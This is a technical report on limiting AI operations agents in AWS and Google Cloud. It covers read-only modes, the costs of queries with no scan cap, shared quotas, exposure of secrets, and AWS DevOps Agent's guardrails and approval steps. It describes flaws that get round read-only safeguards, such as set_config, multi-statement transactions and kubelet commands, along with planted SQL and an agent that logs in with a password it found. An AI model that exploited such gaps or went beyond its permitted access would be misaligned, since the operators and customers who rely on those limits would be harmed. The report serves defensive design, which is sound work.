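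Cloud vendors also offer switches that their software enforces. AWS's older server has a setting called READ_OPERATIONS_ONLY, which is off by default. When a company turns it on, the server refuses any command that isn't on a list. AWS describes the list in one passage as containing known read-only actions, but in another it describes the switch as allowing any operation whose access level isn't Write. AWS's other access levels include Tagging and Permissions management, so if the second description is accurate, the agent could still change who has access to a resource. A test would show which description is correct. AWS calls permissions the primary control, and a role without permission to make changes would stop such a request in either case.

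AWS has replaced that server with a managed one, which it runs for customers and which acts with the caller's permissions. AWS marks each request that comes through its managed MCP servers, and a policy can refer to the mark. A sample policy from AWS denies the deletion of stored files when the request carries the mark, even if another policy allows it. AWS enforces this outside the model, but the rule doesn't cover an agent that uses an ordinary command line, because those requests aren't marked.

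Google provides a separate tool for read-only queries in BigQuery. Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* says that execute_sql_readonly accepts only SQL's SELECT statements, which retrieve data, while execute_sql accepts any statement that BigQuery supports. Google's server enforces this difference, though some queries that look read-only can still have side effects. Both tools are available unless the company blocks one.

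A tool's name is a poor basis for deciding whether to block it. In February 2026, Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* described execute_sql as restricted to SELECT statements. A company that approved the tool by name then would later have been allowing a tool that can delete tables, and only the agent's permissions would protect against a deletion.

Google also lets customers enforce its tool labels. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a policy that denies every call to a tool not labelled read-only, including tools with no label. Google's access system enforces the policy, but the policy still depends on Google having labelled its tools correctly. It also applies only to MCP calls, so an agent that can reach BigQuery's ordinary interface with the same identity can bypass it.

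Optional settings help only the users who turn them on. The MCP maintainers report that about 17% of users turn on read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server. That figure comes from a service for storing and sharing code, not from cloud operations, and some users who leave the mode off presumably want their agents to make changes.

### The price of an unbounded query

Amazon Athena, an AWS service, runs SQL queries on files in cloud storage. AWS charges $5 for each terabyte a query scans. Suppose the shop copies checkout's logs to cloud storage, where they grow by 1 GB an hour, and keeps them for a year. Searching an hour of logs costs half a cent. If the agent leaves out the time range, Athena scans the full year of logs, 8.76 TB, and the query costs $43.80. If the agent then retries that query ten times, the 11 runs together cost $481.80.

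Athena charges for the data a query reads, regardless of how much it returns. Wring, a vendor that blogs about cloud prices, gives the example of a 100 GB text file that costs $0.50 to query even if only ten rows come back. Asking for fewer columns may not lower the price either. In an example from AWS's *Amazon Athena pricing*, a query for one of four columns in a 3 TB text file still scans the entire file and costs €14.80.

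A time range has the same weakness. It lowers the cost only if the shop has partitioned the logs, in this case by storing each hour's logs separately. Otherwise Athena reads the whole year's logs to find the lines from the right hour. A tool that requires a time range should therefore apply it to the partitions as well as to the time written in each log line.

The ten retries are a deliberately bad case. The design guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) warns that an agent that plans one step at a time can get stuck repeating a failed action, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

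Retries cost money only if they scan data. Athena doesn't charge for failed queries, so a query that names a column the table doesn't have should cost nothing. But if the agent searches for the level "ERR" when the logs use "error", the query is valid, so Athena scans everything and charges full price even though it finds no matches.

According to the study notes *Amazon Athena*, a company can group Athena queries into workgroups, each with its own scan limit. Suppose the shop sets a limit of 10 GB per query. Athena cancels any query that exceeds the limit, but AWS still charges for the data already scanned. The costs below assume that Athena stops each query exactly at the limit.

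| Query | Data scanned without a cap | Cost without a cap | Data scanned with a 10 GB cap | Cost with a 10 GB cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One hour | 1 GB | $0.005 | 1 GB | $0.005 |
| One year | 8.76 TB | $43.80 | 10 GB | $0.05 |
| One year, then ten retries | 96.36 TB | $481.80 | 110 GB | $0.55 |

The cap doesn't affect the hour-long search, and it cuts the cost of the worst case by a factor of 876. It also gives the agent an error, which might lead it to notice the missing time range. But the cap blocks a legitimate comparison with last year's traffic, so the shop would need a way for a person to approve a larger search.

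A cap on each query limits the total only if something also limits the number of queries. If n is the number of queries, b the cap in terabytes and p the price per terabyte, the total cost is at most:

C = n × b × p

For an investigation of 20 queries, this gives 20 × 0.01 × $5, or $1. Without a cap, PolicyLayer's limit of 60 calls a minute would do little to control cost, since 60 year-long searches cost $2,628.

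BigQuery's prices are similar. Toolradar's *BigQuery Pricing 2026* (2026) lists $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 TB), with the first tebibyte free each month. After the free allowance, the year-long search would cost about $50. Google's MCP tool has no parameter for a cap on bytes, so a company must set one elsewhere. By default, the tool cancels queries after three minutes, but BigQuery can scan a great deal in that time because it spreads its work over many machines.

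### Shared quotas

Cloud providers limit how fast customers can send requests, and programs in the same account often share one limit. Suppose the shop's account can make 10 requests a second to list or inspect servers, and the program that adds servers when traffic rises uses four of them. The agent then starts inspecting every server, sending 20 requests a second. The provider now receives 24 requests a second and refuses 14. If it refuses the same proportion from each program, fewer than two of the scaling program's requests succeed each second, and that program may be unable to add servers during the incident the agent is investigating. A read-only role wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is only making read requests.

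If the shop limited the agent to five requests a second, the total would be nine and none would fail. The limit has to apply to cloud requests rather than tool calls, because a single tool call could produce hundreds of requests. For example, AWS's managed server has a tool called run_script that runs Python code written by the model, and AWS suggests using it for parallel requests and retries.

MCP requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls, but Google Cloud says its BigQuery server has no limit of its own. Calls count towards BigQuery's general quotas, which other programs may also need. A company can often avoid this conflict by giving the agent a separate account or project with its own quotas. If the agent shares a quota, its software should wait longer after each refused call, so that its retries don't keep the quota exhausted.

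### Load on a production database

BigQuery and Athena are separate from the databases that serve customers, so a slow query there mainly costs money. A query to checkout's orders database competes with purchases for connections, processing time and disk access.

Timeouts can make this worse if they apply only to the agent's side. Suppose the agent sends a query that would take ten minutes, the tool stops waiting after 20 seconds, and the agent retries. Many databases don't immediately detect that the client has stopped waiting. If the old queries keep running, each retry takes another connection, and the agent holds all 20 within seven minutes. Customers would feel the shortage sooner because they need the same connections.

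BigQuery's tools can help avoid such duplicates by returning an identifier when a query takes longer than 20 seconds. The agent can use the identifier to collect the result later or cancel the query. If the agent mistakes this response for a failure and submits the query again, it will still start a second one.

The database should therefore enforce the timeout itself. If it stops each of the agent's queries after five seconds, a retry every 20 seconds never leaves more than one running. The shop can also limit the agent's database account to two connections, which leaves 18 for customers even if the agent sends many queries at once. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, supports both limits. Even with both limits, a five-second query can still put a heavy load on the disk.

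A read replica separates the agent from customers more completely. It is a copy of the database that continuously receives changes from the original. If the agent runs a slow query on the replica, customers can still make purchases on the original, as long as their requests don't also use the replica.

The replica can mislead the agent, though, because it may be seconds or minutes behind and missing the latest orders. It also has its own connections and may have its own settings. In the checkout example, the replica could still have a limit of 200 connections and almost no queue, so an agent that checked only the replica might rule out the actual cause. The agent should read the original database's connection limit from AWS's configuration service and its connection count from CloudWatch, since neither takes up a database connection.

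## What read-only access can still disclose or change

The checkout agent only has to read one database setting to find the lowered connection limit. The quickest way to permit this is to attach ReadOnlyAccess, a ready-made policy that AWS maintains. But that policy would also let the agent open stored files, read whole tables and receive messages meant for other programs.

### What broad read roles expose

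AWS offers three ready-made policies that might seem to suit an agent that only investigates. The table is based on the descriptions in AWS's guide to policies for job functions and, for ReadOnlyAccess, the published list of actions.

| Policy | Stored files and table rows | Log contents | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReadOnlyAccess | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most services |
| SecurityAudit | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, for many services |
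| ViewOnlyAccess | No | No | Only lists of resources and basic metadata |

The guide warns that *ReadOnlyAccess* includes the data in S3, AWS's file storage, and DynamoDB, one of its databases. The May 2026 version of the policy also lets a role search any log, download source code and read the company's correspondence with AWS's support staff. These permissions cover every resource in the account unless another policy or an encryption key blocks the request. But the policy doesn't let a role read the values of secrets in Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys, though the role can list and describe them.

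Customers noticed early on that the policy was broad. Alestic's *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Too Permissive (For Us)* (2015) describes a company that wanted its read-only roles to show which resources existed but not the sensitive data in them, so it removed some of the policy's permissions.

AWS also keeps changing the policy. It published version 185 on 18 May 2026 and had reached version 188 by 21 July. An agent with ReadOnlyAccess can therefore gain permissions without the customer deciding to grant them. Customers can't edit the policy, but they can copy it and edit the copy. They then have to add permissions for new services themselves.

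AWS recommends ViewOnlyAccess on its question-and-answer site, re:Post, for listing and describing resources without reading data. A company should still check the policy's actions before relying on it to block access to data. In its guide, AWS says the policy cannot read the contents of resources but also says it grants "Get" actions, and in S3 a "Get" action can return either a setting or a file.

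None of the three policies is well suited to investigating the slow checkout. By AWS's description, ViewOnlyAccess would hide the log lines about connection timeouts. SecurityAudit would show them, but it was designed for people looking for security breaches across a whole account. AWS recommends writing a custom policy but acknowledges that this takes time and expertise.

### Secrets in configuration

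An agent that can read only settings may still see passwords. For example, AWS Lambda runs short programs, called functions, without the customer having to manage a server. Each function's settings include its memory, its time limit, and any environment variables, which are named values that the program reads when it runs. Programmers often store database addresses in these variables, and sometimes database passwords.

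The GetFunctionConfiguration action returns a function's settings together, including its environment variables. AWS encrypts environment variables in storage, but by default it decrypts them for any caller with permission to read the function's settings. AWS's sample policies for its operations agent grant this permission, and one limits it to functions whose names begin with "production-".

Suppose the shop has a function called "production-checkout-payment", which keeps the password to the orders database in an environment variable. The agent requests the function's settings to check whether its time limit is too short, and receives the password as well. The agent has made no mistake, since it asked a sensible question about the right function. The name restriction doesn't help either, because this is a production function.

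The same sample policies allow GetFunction, which also returns a temporary link to the function's code. A stricter policy that let the agent only list functions might still expose environment variables, because Lambda's list action returns them too.

A leaked password can also let the agent get around its permissions. If the agent has a command line and a network connection to the orders database, it could log in as the checkout program and change orders, because the database would check the password and the checkout account's permissions, not the agent's AWS role. An agent might do this without any malicious instruction, for example if its own database login failed and it tried the other password it had found.

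### Where the data goes next

The function's settings, including the password, enter the model's context as text. Agent software commonly sends the accumulated context with every call to the model, so if the password arrives after the third of 20 calls, the software sends it 17 more times. If an outside company runs the model, the password has also left the shop's systems. Telling the model not to repeat passwords doesn't stop the software from sending them.

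The model may then quote the settings in its chat reply or in the ticket as evidence for its diagnosis. Suppose four engineers can read the orders database, but 300 employees can read the tickets. An order quoted in a ticket would expose the customer's address to all 300 employees, and the ticket system might also email it to everyone following the incident.

Companies also keep records of what their agents do, since an engineer may need to check how an agent reached its conclusion. But the records can contain everything the agent read. The May 2026 version of the ReadOnlyAccess policy lets a role read AWS DevOps Agent's chats and its journal, where it records its investigations. An employee with that policy can't read a password in Secrets Manager, but could find it in the journal if the agent had copied it there. If the shop logs the model's inputs in CloudWatch, another agent could retrieve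 the password during a log search.

The shop can make a leaked password useless by changing it, even if copies remain, but it can't change a customer's home address and would have to find and delete every copy of the address. Keeping personal data out of the model's context is therefore especially important.

### Reading a message can delay it

Some requests that appear only to read data also change something. The security advisories on these requests don't include data on how often agents have made them by accident, so the likelihood of a mistake has to be judged from how each request works.

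Amazon SQS is a service that holds messages until a program is ready to process them. When a program receives a message, SQS hides it from other programs for 30 seconds by default, so that two programs don't do the same work. ReadOnlyAccess includes permission to receive messages. If the checkout agent receives a few payment messages to see what they contain, those payments are delayed. If it receives the same messages repeatedly, SQS may move them to a separate queue for failed messages, depending on the shop's settings.

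An honest agent could easily do this, because inspecting a queue is a reasonable step when requests are piling up. The shop can prevent it by denying the agent permission to receive messages while still letting it read the queue's length. The agent then couldn't identify a malformed message that was holding up the rest.

### Functions inside a SELECT

A SELECT statement can call database functions, some of which do more than return a value. *Your "Read-Only" Database MCP Probably Isn't*, a post from the vendor AI2SQL, explains that a SELECT that calls a harmful function passes two common checks, one for words such as "update" and "delete" and one for whether the statement is a SELECT.

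This type of flaw affected AWS's MCP server for PostgreSQL. The server checked queries against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), carefully written SQL could change data despite the read-only restriction. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) identifies the missing entry as set_config, a function that changes database settings. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.1.7, which HOL dates to 25 June 2026, and published its bulletin on 4 September.

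An agent is unlikely to trigger this flaw by mistake. It might call set_config to choose a time zone, but to change an order it would also have to remove the read-only restriction and write an update. AWS describes an attacker who plants SQL in text that the server later handles. The agent could then carry out the attack without its user intending any change.

Ending other programs' connections is a more plausible accident. PostgreSQL has a function for this, which administrators usually call from a SELECT when a database runs out of connections. The checkout agent is investigating that problem, and its training may have included this remedy. PostgreSQL's read-only mode doesn't block the function, because ending a connection changes no stored data. If the agent uses the same database account as checkout, it could cut off customers in the middle of a purchase. If it has its own account without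 special privileges, it can't end checkout's connections.

### A read permission that reaches running programs

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, isolated packages that hold a program and the files it needs. A component called the kubelet manages the containers on each server. Other programs can request measurements and logs from it, or have it run commands inside the containers. According to Kubernetes (2026), almost all of these operations used to depend on a single permission, nodes/proxy. A monitoring tool that needed only measurements therefore needed a permission that also covered running commands.

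In early 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton showed that the "get" version of a Kubernetes permission, which was supposed to allow only reading, was enough to run commands. For one type of connection, the kubelet checked permissions based on the opening request, which looks like a read, and didn't check for write permission before accepting a command. Kubernetes says that the default permissions in dozens of widely used installation packages carry this risk, and that commands run this way don't appear in Kubernetes logs.

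Kubernetes has since split the broad permission into narrower ones, including permissions for measurements, logs and lists of running programs. The change became standard in version 1.36, released in April 2026. A tool with only the permissions for measurements can't run commands.

But upgrading doesn't fix existing roles. The kubelet still accepts the broad permission if a narrower one is missing, so that older tools keep working. Limanowski and Brown (2026) report in *When “Read-Only” Isn’t* that the Kubernetes maintainers have effectively classified the original behaviour as working as intended. A company therefore has to find each role with nodes/proxy and replace the permission, and some tools may stop working if the replacement leaves out a permission they need.

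An agent is very unlikely to trigger this by accident, because it would have to contact the kubelet directly with an unusual type of connection. The usual Kubernetes command for running something in a container goes through a different component, which would refuse a read-only agent because it requires a separate permission. The greater danger is that an attacker who gains control of the agent or its credentials could run commands in every container on the server.

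### An incomplete read-only wrapper

Anthropic published an early MCP server for PostgreSQL as a reference for other programmers. The server was meant to let agents query a database without changing it, so it placed each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of statements in which PostgreSQL blocks changes to stored data.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found that the MCP server it examined accepted several statements in one query. One statement could end the read-only transaction, and any after it would run without the restriction. Datadog showed that a single request could delete all the tables.

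The repair makes PostgreSQL reject queries with more than one statement and closes the connection after each query. Before the repair, the server reused connections, so one user could change a setting, such as the query time limit, and cause another user's queries to fail. A database account without write permission would have prevented the deletion but not this interference.

The faulty version stayed in use after a researcher first reported the problem in November 2024. Anthropic repaired the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but didn't update the published package. In August 2025, that package was still being downloaded about 21,000 times a week. Download counts include automated installations, so they don't show how many companies exposed a database.

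An honest agent could trigger the flaw, but probably not often. A simple attempt to update an order would fail as intended. The agent would have to send a longer script that happened to end the transaction before making a change. It might do this by copying a maintenance script from a troubleshooting guide, but it would already be trying to do more than read.

Other servers have had similar flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* (2025) records that a server by ExecuteAutomation didn't properly enforce its read-only mode. Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL* says that the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around the read-only restrictions of 14 servers in July 2026. This account is second-hand, comes from a vendor, and gives the wrong year for Datadog's study. The problem seems common, but the failure rate is unknown because it isn't clear how many servers Hildebrand tested.

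### Keeping sensitive data from the agent

A metadata-only role lets the agent see which resources exist and how they are configured, but not what they contain. AccuKnox's *AWS IAM Permissions Reference* describes a security scanner that uses 403 permissions. The scanner can list and describe DynamoDB tables and backups, but it lacks the actions, such as Query and Scan, that a ReadOnlyAccess role could use to read the rows. AccuKnox says its scanner never reads the contents of stored objects.

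Such a role can still expose passwords kept in settings. AccuKnox's list includes an action that can return a server's startup script, where programmers sometimes put passwords. The role also limits what an agent can diagnose. The checkout agent could see the lowered connection limit but not the log lines showing that customers were waiting for connections. The shop could add permission to search the 12 relevant log groups, but those logs might contain personal data.

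A separate secret store is probably the best way to protect passwords. If the shop moves the database password to Secrets Manager, the payment function's settings need only the secret's name. Then even a role with ReadOnlyAccess can't get the password through either service. The agent can still see when someone last changed the secret, which may be enough to diagnose a login failure after a password change. The shop has to pay for the store and change the function's code to fetch the password, and checkout may fail if the store is unavailable.

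Encrypting the environment variables with the shop's own key takes less work. AWS then withholds their values from a role that can read the function's settings but can't use the key. This hides every value, even harmless ones, so if someone has pointed the function at the wrong database, the agent can't see the address that would reveal the mistake.

Masking replaces sensitive values before they reach the model. For example, the shop could write a tool that returns a function's time limit and the names of its environment variables, but includes only the variable values that an engineer has approved. An approved list is safer than a list of forbidden names, because a programmer may give a password an unexpected name. But someone has to maintain the approved list, and the agent will miss faults in any value the list leaves out.

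Log lines are harder to mask because they contain free text. Software can recognize email addresses and card numbers by their format, but not every name or address. It may also mask an order number that resembles a card number. If the software replaces every value with "hidden", the agent can't tell whether a thousand errors came from one customer or from a thousand. Replacing each customer's identifier with a consistent label, such as "customer 7", preserves that distinction. Someone could still identify a customer by combining the label with other details, such as the time and contents of an order.

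CloudWatch can mask sensitive data in logs and show the original only to roles with a separate permission, which ReadOnlyAccess doesn't include. It masks only entries that arrive after the company turns masking on, so older entries stay readable until the company deletes them.

### Enforcing read-only access in the database

To prevent database changes, AWS recommends giving the MCP server its own PostgreSQL account with only the permissions it needs. A read-only agent should be able only to connect and run SELECT on the relevant parts of the database. PostgreSQL then refuses an update to the orders table even if the MCP server fails to recognize it as an update. Writing about a flaw in another server, Postgres MCP Pro, the news site Forkast similarly argues that software checks between the agent and the database don't provide the same protection as the database's own permissions.

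The effect of a second flaw in AWS's MCP server depended on the agent's database account. AWS (2026) reports that a query could start a program on the database server even though the MCP server was in read-only mode. This affected only databases that a company managed itself, and only if the agent's account was an administrator or had explicit permission to run programs.

AWS also advises making all of the account's transactions read-only by default, which covers a gap in the permissions. A PostgreSQL function can run with its owner's permissions, so an agent that can't change a table may be able to call a function that does. A read-only transaction blocks that change. But a session can turn the default off, so it protects against accidents better than against attacks, and the company should also withdraw permission to call such functions. A PostgreSQL read replica, which the shop might already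 use to limit the load on the main database, rejects changes to its data whatever the session's settings.

None of these measures hides customers' names from an agent that can run SELECT on the orders table. To hide them, the shop could create a view (a saved query that behaves like a table) with only the time and status of each order. The agent's account would have access to the view but not the table. A programmer would have to update the view whenever an investigation needed another column.

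A restricted account also shows less of what the database is doing. PostgreSQL normally hides the text of other users' running queries, so the checkout agent could count the connections but not find out which query was delaying them. The shop can grant a monitoring permission that reveals the text. However, a query that looks up a customer by email address often contains the address, so the agent could then see personal data that the view was meant to hide.

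## How deployed operations agents are limited in practice

Operations agents bought from a supplier come with built-in limits. AWS DevOps Agent, which became generally available on 30 March 2026, combines such limits with the customer's own permissions. AWS publishes the policies, and Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, traced their history and tested them in a working account. AWS has changed them almost every month, so each result applies only to the date of the test.

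### The layers around AWS DevOps Agent

A company uses the agent through an Agent Space, a workspace with its own connected accounts, tools and users. The shop could create a space for checkout and connect only the production account. AWS re:Post's *Deploying AWS DevOps Agent in Multi-Account Enterprise Environments* suggests a separate space for each business unit. In every connected account, the agent takes on a role that the company controls.

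| Layer | Who controls it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Customer | Grants the agent's permissions in one account |
| Managed policy (AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy) | AWS writes it and the customer attaches it | Supplies the default permissions |
| Optional permissions | AWS lists them and the customer adds them | Extend the defaults, for example to stored files |
| Vendor guardrail | AWS | Caps what the agent can do in any session |

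AWS (2026) describes the guardrail as a session policy that its software attaches whenever the agent takes on the customer's role. The agent can use a permission only if both the role and the guardrail allow it:

E = R ∩ (M ∪ A)

Here, R is the set of requests the role allows, M the set in the managed policy, and A the set of optional permissions. If the shop attaches only the managed policy, E equals M. If an engineer attaches administrator rights during an outage, R contains every request, so E becomes the union of M and A. The agent still can't terminate a server or delete a database row, but it gains every optional permission.

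AWS doesn't know which services a customer wants the agent to investigate, so the guardrail can't allow access to checkout while blocking payroll. The managed policy doesn't separate them either, since most of its permissions apply to every resource in the account. Only the customer's role can limit the agent to particular services.

AWS's *Document history* dates the first description of the guardrail to 7 May 2026, more than five weeks after general availability. AWS may have enforced the guardrail earlier, but before that description appeared, a customer couldn't have learned from the documentation why the agent ignored a permission in its role.

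Because the guardrail is a session policy, a resource-based policy that grants access directly to the agent's session may bypass it, as it can with other session policies. A customer would have to write such a policy, and the bypass might still not work, because AWS mentions further internal access controls without specifying them. Takayama's tests don't cover this case.

### How the default policy has grown

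Takayama compared the versions of the managed policy up to version 9, which was the latest on 31 July 2026.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 March | First version |
| 2 | 23 April | More database performance data; list of service quotas |
| 3 | 7 May | All "Get" actions for cost data, instead of two named ones |
| 4 | 11 May | None |
| 5 | 1 June | Security findings; resources affected by AWS outages |
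| 6 | 6 June | The agent's own stored instructions and files |
| 7 | 24 June | Threat and vulnerability findings; log entries in sequence; list of users |
| 8 | 26 June | 14 actions for the data catalogue; certificates; billing exports |
| 9 | 2 July | Two more catalogue actions; nine actions for private network links |

Seven of the eight revisions expanded the agent's access, and the other changed nothing. Takayama found that no access was removed after version 7, and the revision history lists no removals before it.

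Some revisions replaced named actions with a pattern, such as one that matches every cost action beginning with "Get". A pattern also covers matching actions that AWS creates later, so the agent can gain permissions without a new version of the policy.

Nearly all the added permissions are read-only, but the policy also lets the agent open support cases. Version 7 moved the write actions into a separate statement, which makes them easier to find. The setup instructions in AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability* add another write permission to the agent's role, which lets the agent create one specific role that AWS's resource search service needs.

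The distinction between default and optional permissions can also mislead customers. AWS Systems Manager stores named settings for programs, sometimes including passwords. In July, AWS listed GetParameter, which reads one setting, as optional. But the May version of the default policy in AWS's user guide already included GetParameters, which reads several settings by name. A customer who left out the optional permission might therefore wrongly believe that the agent couldn't read any settings. Encrypted values have some extra protection because the agent may also need permission to decrypt them.

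A customer can avoid this gradual growth by writing a custom policy for the role. Since E can't exceed R, later additions to the managed policy wouldn't reach the agent. A narrow role can keep the agent from finding root causes, so AWS advises including everything an application depends on, such as its networks, load balancers, databases, monitoring and identity settings. For checkout, this would cover much more than the servers that run it.

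An engineer may not notice that the agent lacks access. The agent builds a map of an application's resources, and AWS warned during the product's preview that the map could show resources the agent couldn't fully read. The orders database might appear on the map even if the agent's role doesn't allow it to read the database's settings. An engineer could then assume that the agent had checked the connection limit and found nothing wrong.

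### A read that needed a write

Takayama's most informative tests involve Athena, the AWS service that runs SQL on stored files. Athena finds those files through a catalogue of each table's columns and location, kept in Glue, another AWS service.

In June 2026, Takayama gave the agent's role the optional permission to start Athena queries. AWS accepted the query, but the guardrail blocked the agent from looking up the database and table in Glue, so Athena never scanned the data. At that time, a customer could follow AWS's list of optional permissions and still have a feature that didn't work.

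On 31 July, after AWS had added the Glue permissions, Takayama repeated the test, this time with administrator rights attached to the role. The agent's task was to count the events in a table of AWS activity logs. It found the database and the table, looked up where Athena would store the result, and started the query. Athena scanned about 6.25 GB in 68.5 seconds. The query then failed because Athena saves results as a file in S3 and AWS denied permission to write that file.

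This is a good test of the guardrail because the role had administrator rights and was therefore unlikely to have caused the error. AWS also lists S3's PutObject, the action for storing a file, among those the guardrail blocks. However, the error message also mentioned the bucket's ownership and encryption as possible causes, and Takayama didn't test them separately.

A SQL query that counts rows only reads data, but running it requires AWS permissions to read the catalogue and log files and to write to the results bucket. The guardrail blocks writes by action, so it blocked every use of PutObject, including the one that would have saved a harmless result file.

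AWS couldn't safely fix this by allowing PutObject everywhere, because the action can overwrite existing files. It could allow the action only in the results bucket, whose location the agent had already looked up. The session policy would then have to differ between customers, or AWS would have to rely on the permissions in customers' roles to limit which buckets the agent could write to.

The refusal also came after Athena had done the scanning, so the guardrail kept the count from the agent but didn't prevent the load on the service. An agent that retried would have repeated the whole scan.

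The agent handled this failure well, reporting that the table existed and that the problem was with the result's destination. But AWS had returned an explicit error, and Takayama's prompt had asked for the exact message of any permission error, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have behaved without that request.

The result seems to conflict with AWS's announcement in *What's new* that, since 1 June, the agent has queried stored logs larger than 1 GB through Athena when a CloudWatch search times out. Takayama's query covered more than 1 GB and failed two months after that date. The fallback may use a different route or work only with certain settings, so the test doesn't disprove the announcement. A customer who depends on the fallback should try it before an incident.

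### From a few optional permissions to nearly every read

AWS has widened the optional permissions much faster than the default policy.

| Date in 2026 | What a customer could add |
|---|---|
| May | Reading files in S3; details of private network links |
| 25 June | Also Athena queries, one catalogue action and decryption |
| 31 July | Also rows in DynamoDB tables, individual log records, support correspondence and program settings |
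| 5 August | Every action in ReadOnlyAccess, plus starting and stopping Athena queries and decryption |

In July, AWS removed access to the details of private network links from the list of optional permissions because it had moved that access into the default managed policy. A permission that customers once had to choose can therefore become a default for everyone who uses that policy.

Since the August change, the guardrail still blocks most modifications but no longer does much to limit what a role with excessive permissions can read. In May, an engineer who attached administrator rights by mistake would have exposed stored files but not the rows of DynamoDB tables. After 5 August, the same mistake would expose both, along with most of the other data that ReadOnlyAccess covers.

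According to AWS, a customer can now also let the agent receive messages from SQS queues, so the guardrail wouldn't stop the agent from delaying payments while inspecting a queue. This conclusion is based on the published policies because Takayama's July test came before the change.

The change probably didn't fix Takayama's Athena query. Neither ReadOnlyAccess nor the three extra actions include PutObject, so the agent would still lack permission to save the result. Takayama suggests instead using the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment where it can write and run code. AWS introduced a preview of the sandbox in July and says the sandbox allows only read-only calls to AWS.

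### What the guardrail doesn't cover

The guardrail applies to the agent's sessions in AWS accounts. The agent can also call tools on MCP servers that the customer connects, with a limit of 500 tools per Agent Space since May 2026, up from 40. These servers can have their own credentials for other systems. If the shop connected one that used an administrator's password for the orders database, the agent could change orders and the guardrail would not apply. AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that these servers allow only read-only actions.

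AWS also leaves the protection of personal data to the customer. The agent doesn't filter personal data out of its findings, recommendations or chat replies, and AWS advises customers to remove it before it enters their logs. This advice doesn't help with personal data in a database or a stored file, which customers can now let the agent read. To stop an attacker from hiding what the agent did, the agent can't alter its journal after writing it, so it also can't remove a customer's address that it recorded by mistake.

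A company's limits on regions don't fully apply to the agent either. AWS stores the agent's data in the region of the Agent Space but may process the model's inputs elsewhere. Processing stays within the EU for a space there, but for spaces in Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo, AWS may use regions anywhere in the world. AWS says that customers' organization-wide policies on where their content may go don't affect this processing. The shop's rule allowing only the Ireland and Virginia regions would therefore not keep log lines in Ireland while the model processes them.

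A false diagnosis can also mislead later investigations. Since 19 June, the agent has by default kept a memory of recurring root causes for each alarm. If it repeatedly and wrongly blamed slow checkouts on traffic surges, it might remember that cause and start the next investigation with the same wrong suspicion. Since September, it has also recorded a lesson when someone submits corrective feedback, but an engineer has to notice the mistake first. AWS says the memories make investigations faster and more accurate, but its change log gives no measurements.

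AWS has changed the agent's software to address some wrong queries that permissions can't prevent. On 27 May, it announced that the agent would detect repeated identical calls and try something else. The next day, it announced a dedicated tool for calculating the timestamps in CloudWatch searches, so that they cover the period the user requested. The agent had presumably sometimes searched the wrong dates, although AWS doesn't say how often. Takayama tested permissions rather than the accuracy of queries, so these tests can't show how well either fix works.

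### Changes with an operator's approval

In June 2026, AWS still said that the agent's tools couldn't change resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases. It counted this among the agent's defences against malicious instructions hidden in logs. On 25 August, AWS introduced directed actions, operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform, including changes to AWS resources. AWS leaves changes off by default. To allow them, a customer must register a second role in each account and then turn on the feature.

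AWS supplies a ready-made policy for the second role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026). Its first version, dated 23 June, allowed ten write actions, such as resizing a group of servers or modifying a database. By 19 August, AWS had replaced it with a version that allows every action on every resource, except in nine services that manage identities, accounts and credentials. It also allows eight read-only actions in those nine services. Because the new version lists the services it excludes instead of those it allows, it also allows actions in services that AWS launches later.

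The agent never receives all these permissions at once. The documentation that Classmethod quotes describes the role as a ceiling. An operator must approve every change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials with a session policy for the approved operation and resources. Even with a broad role and an operator's approval, the agent can build that policy only from a list of actions that AWS maintains.

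AWS says the agent also refuses some operations outright:

| Refused operation | AWS's reason |
|---|---|
| Deleting resources, such as servers, tables or stored files | A person should do this with their own credentials |
| Changing permissions boundaries | Boundaries limit the agent, so it shouldn't be able to alter them |
| Handing a role to another service | The service could then act with permissions the agent lacks |

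Despite these checks, the broad role would matter if AWS's software made a mistake, such as attaching a session policy that was too wide. The role would then be the last limit under the customer's control, and the ready-made policy would stop very little. The shop could write a narrower policy that allows changes only to checkout's servers and the settings of the orders database. AWS recommends tailoring the role to the actions the customer wants the agent to take.

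Classmethod tried the new feature three days after its release, using two faults from an AWS demonstration. For the first, the tester deleted a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and proposed restoring the rule. When the tester asked it to do so, the product blocked the action because it wasn't on AWS's list, even though the role allowed it.

The second fault was a broken network route. The agent proposed adding a route, asked for approval and made the change after the tester clicked a button. The tester confirmed in AWS's console that the route existed and that the application had recovered.

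These two runs support AWS's claims that its list can override a broad role and that the agent asks before making a change. They also show a drawback of the list, which blocked what appears to have been the right repair. Classmethod didn't report asking the agent to delete anything, so the only evidence for the outright refusals is AWS's own account. It also didn't test what happens when the agent proposes a harmful change.

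Approval is the main protection in that case. Suppose the agent wrongly blames the slow checkout on traffic and proposes adding servers. If AWS's list includes that action and the operator approves it, the session policy will allow it, even though it lengthens the queue for the orders database. The policy limits the agent to the approved action, but only the operator can judge whether that action is a good idea. During an outage, an operator under pressure may have little information besides the agent's own explanation.

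### An agent with only the customer's limits

Companies can also build an operations agent from a general tool and supply all the limits themselves. Classmethod's *Safe AWS operations with AI* describes one based on the command-line version of Kiro, AWS's coding agent. The agent normally works through a role with ReadOnlyAccess. For changes, the user switches to a second role with PowerUserAccess, a ready-made AWS policy that allows most actions outside identity and account management. The server that runs the agent has its own role, which can do little except switch to the other two.

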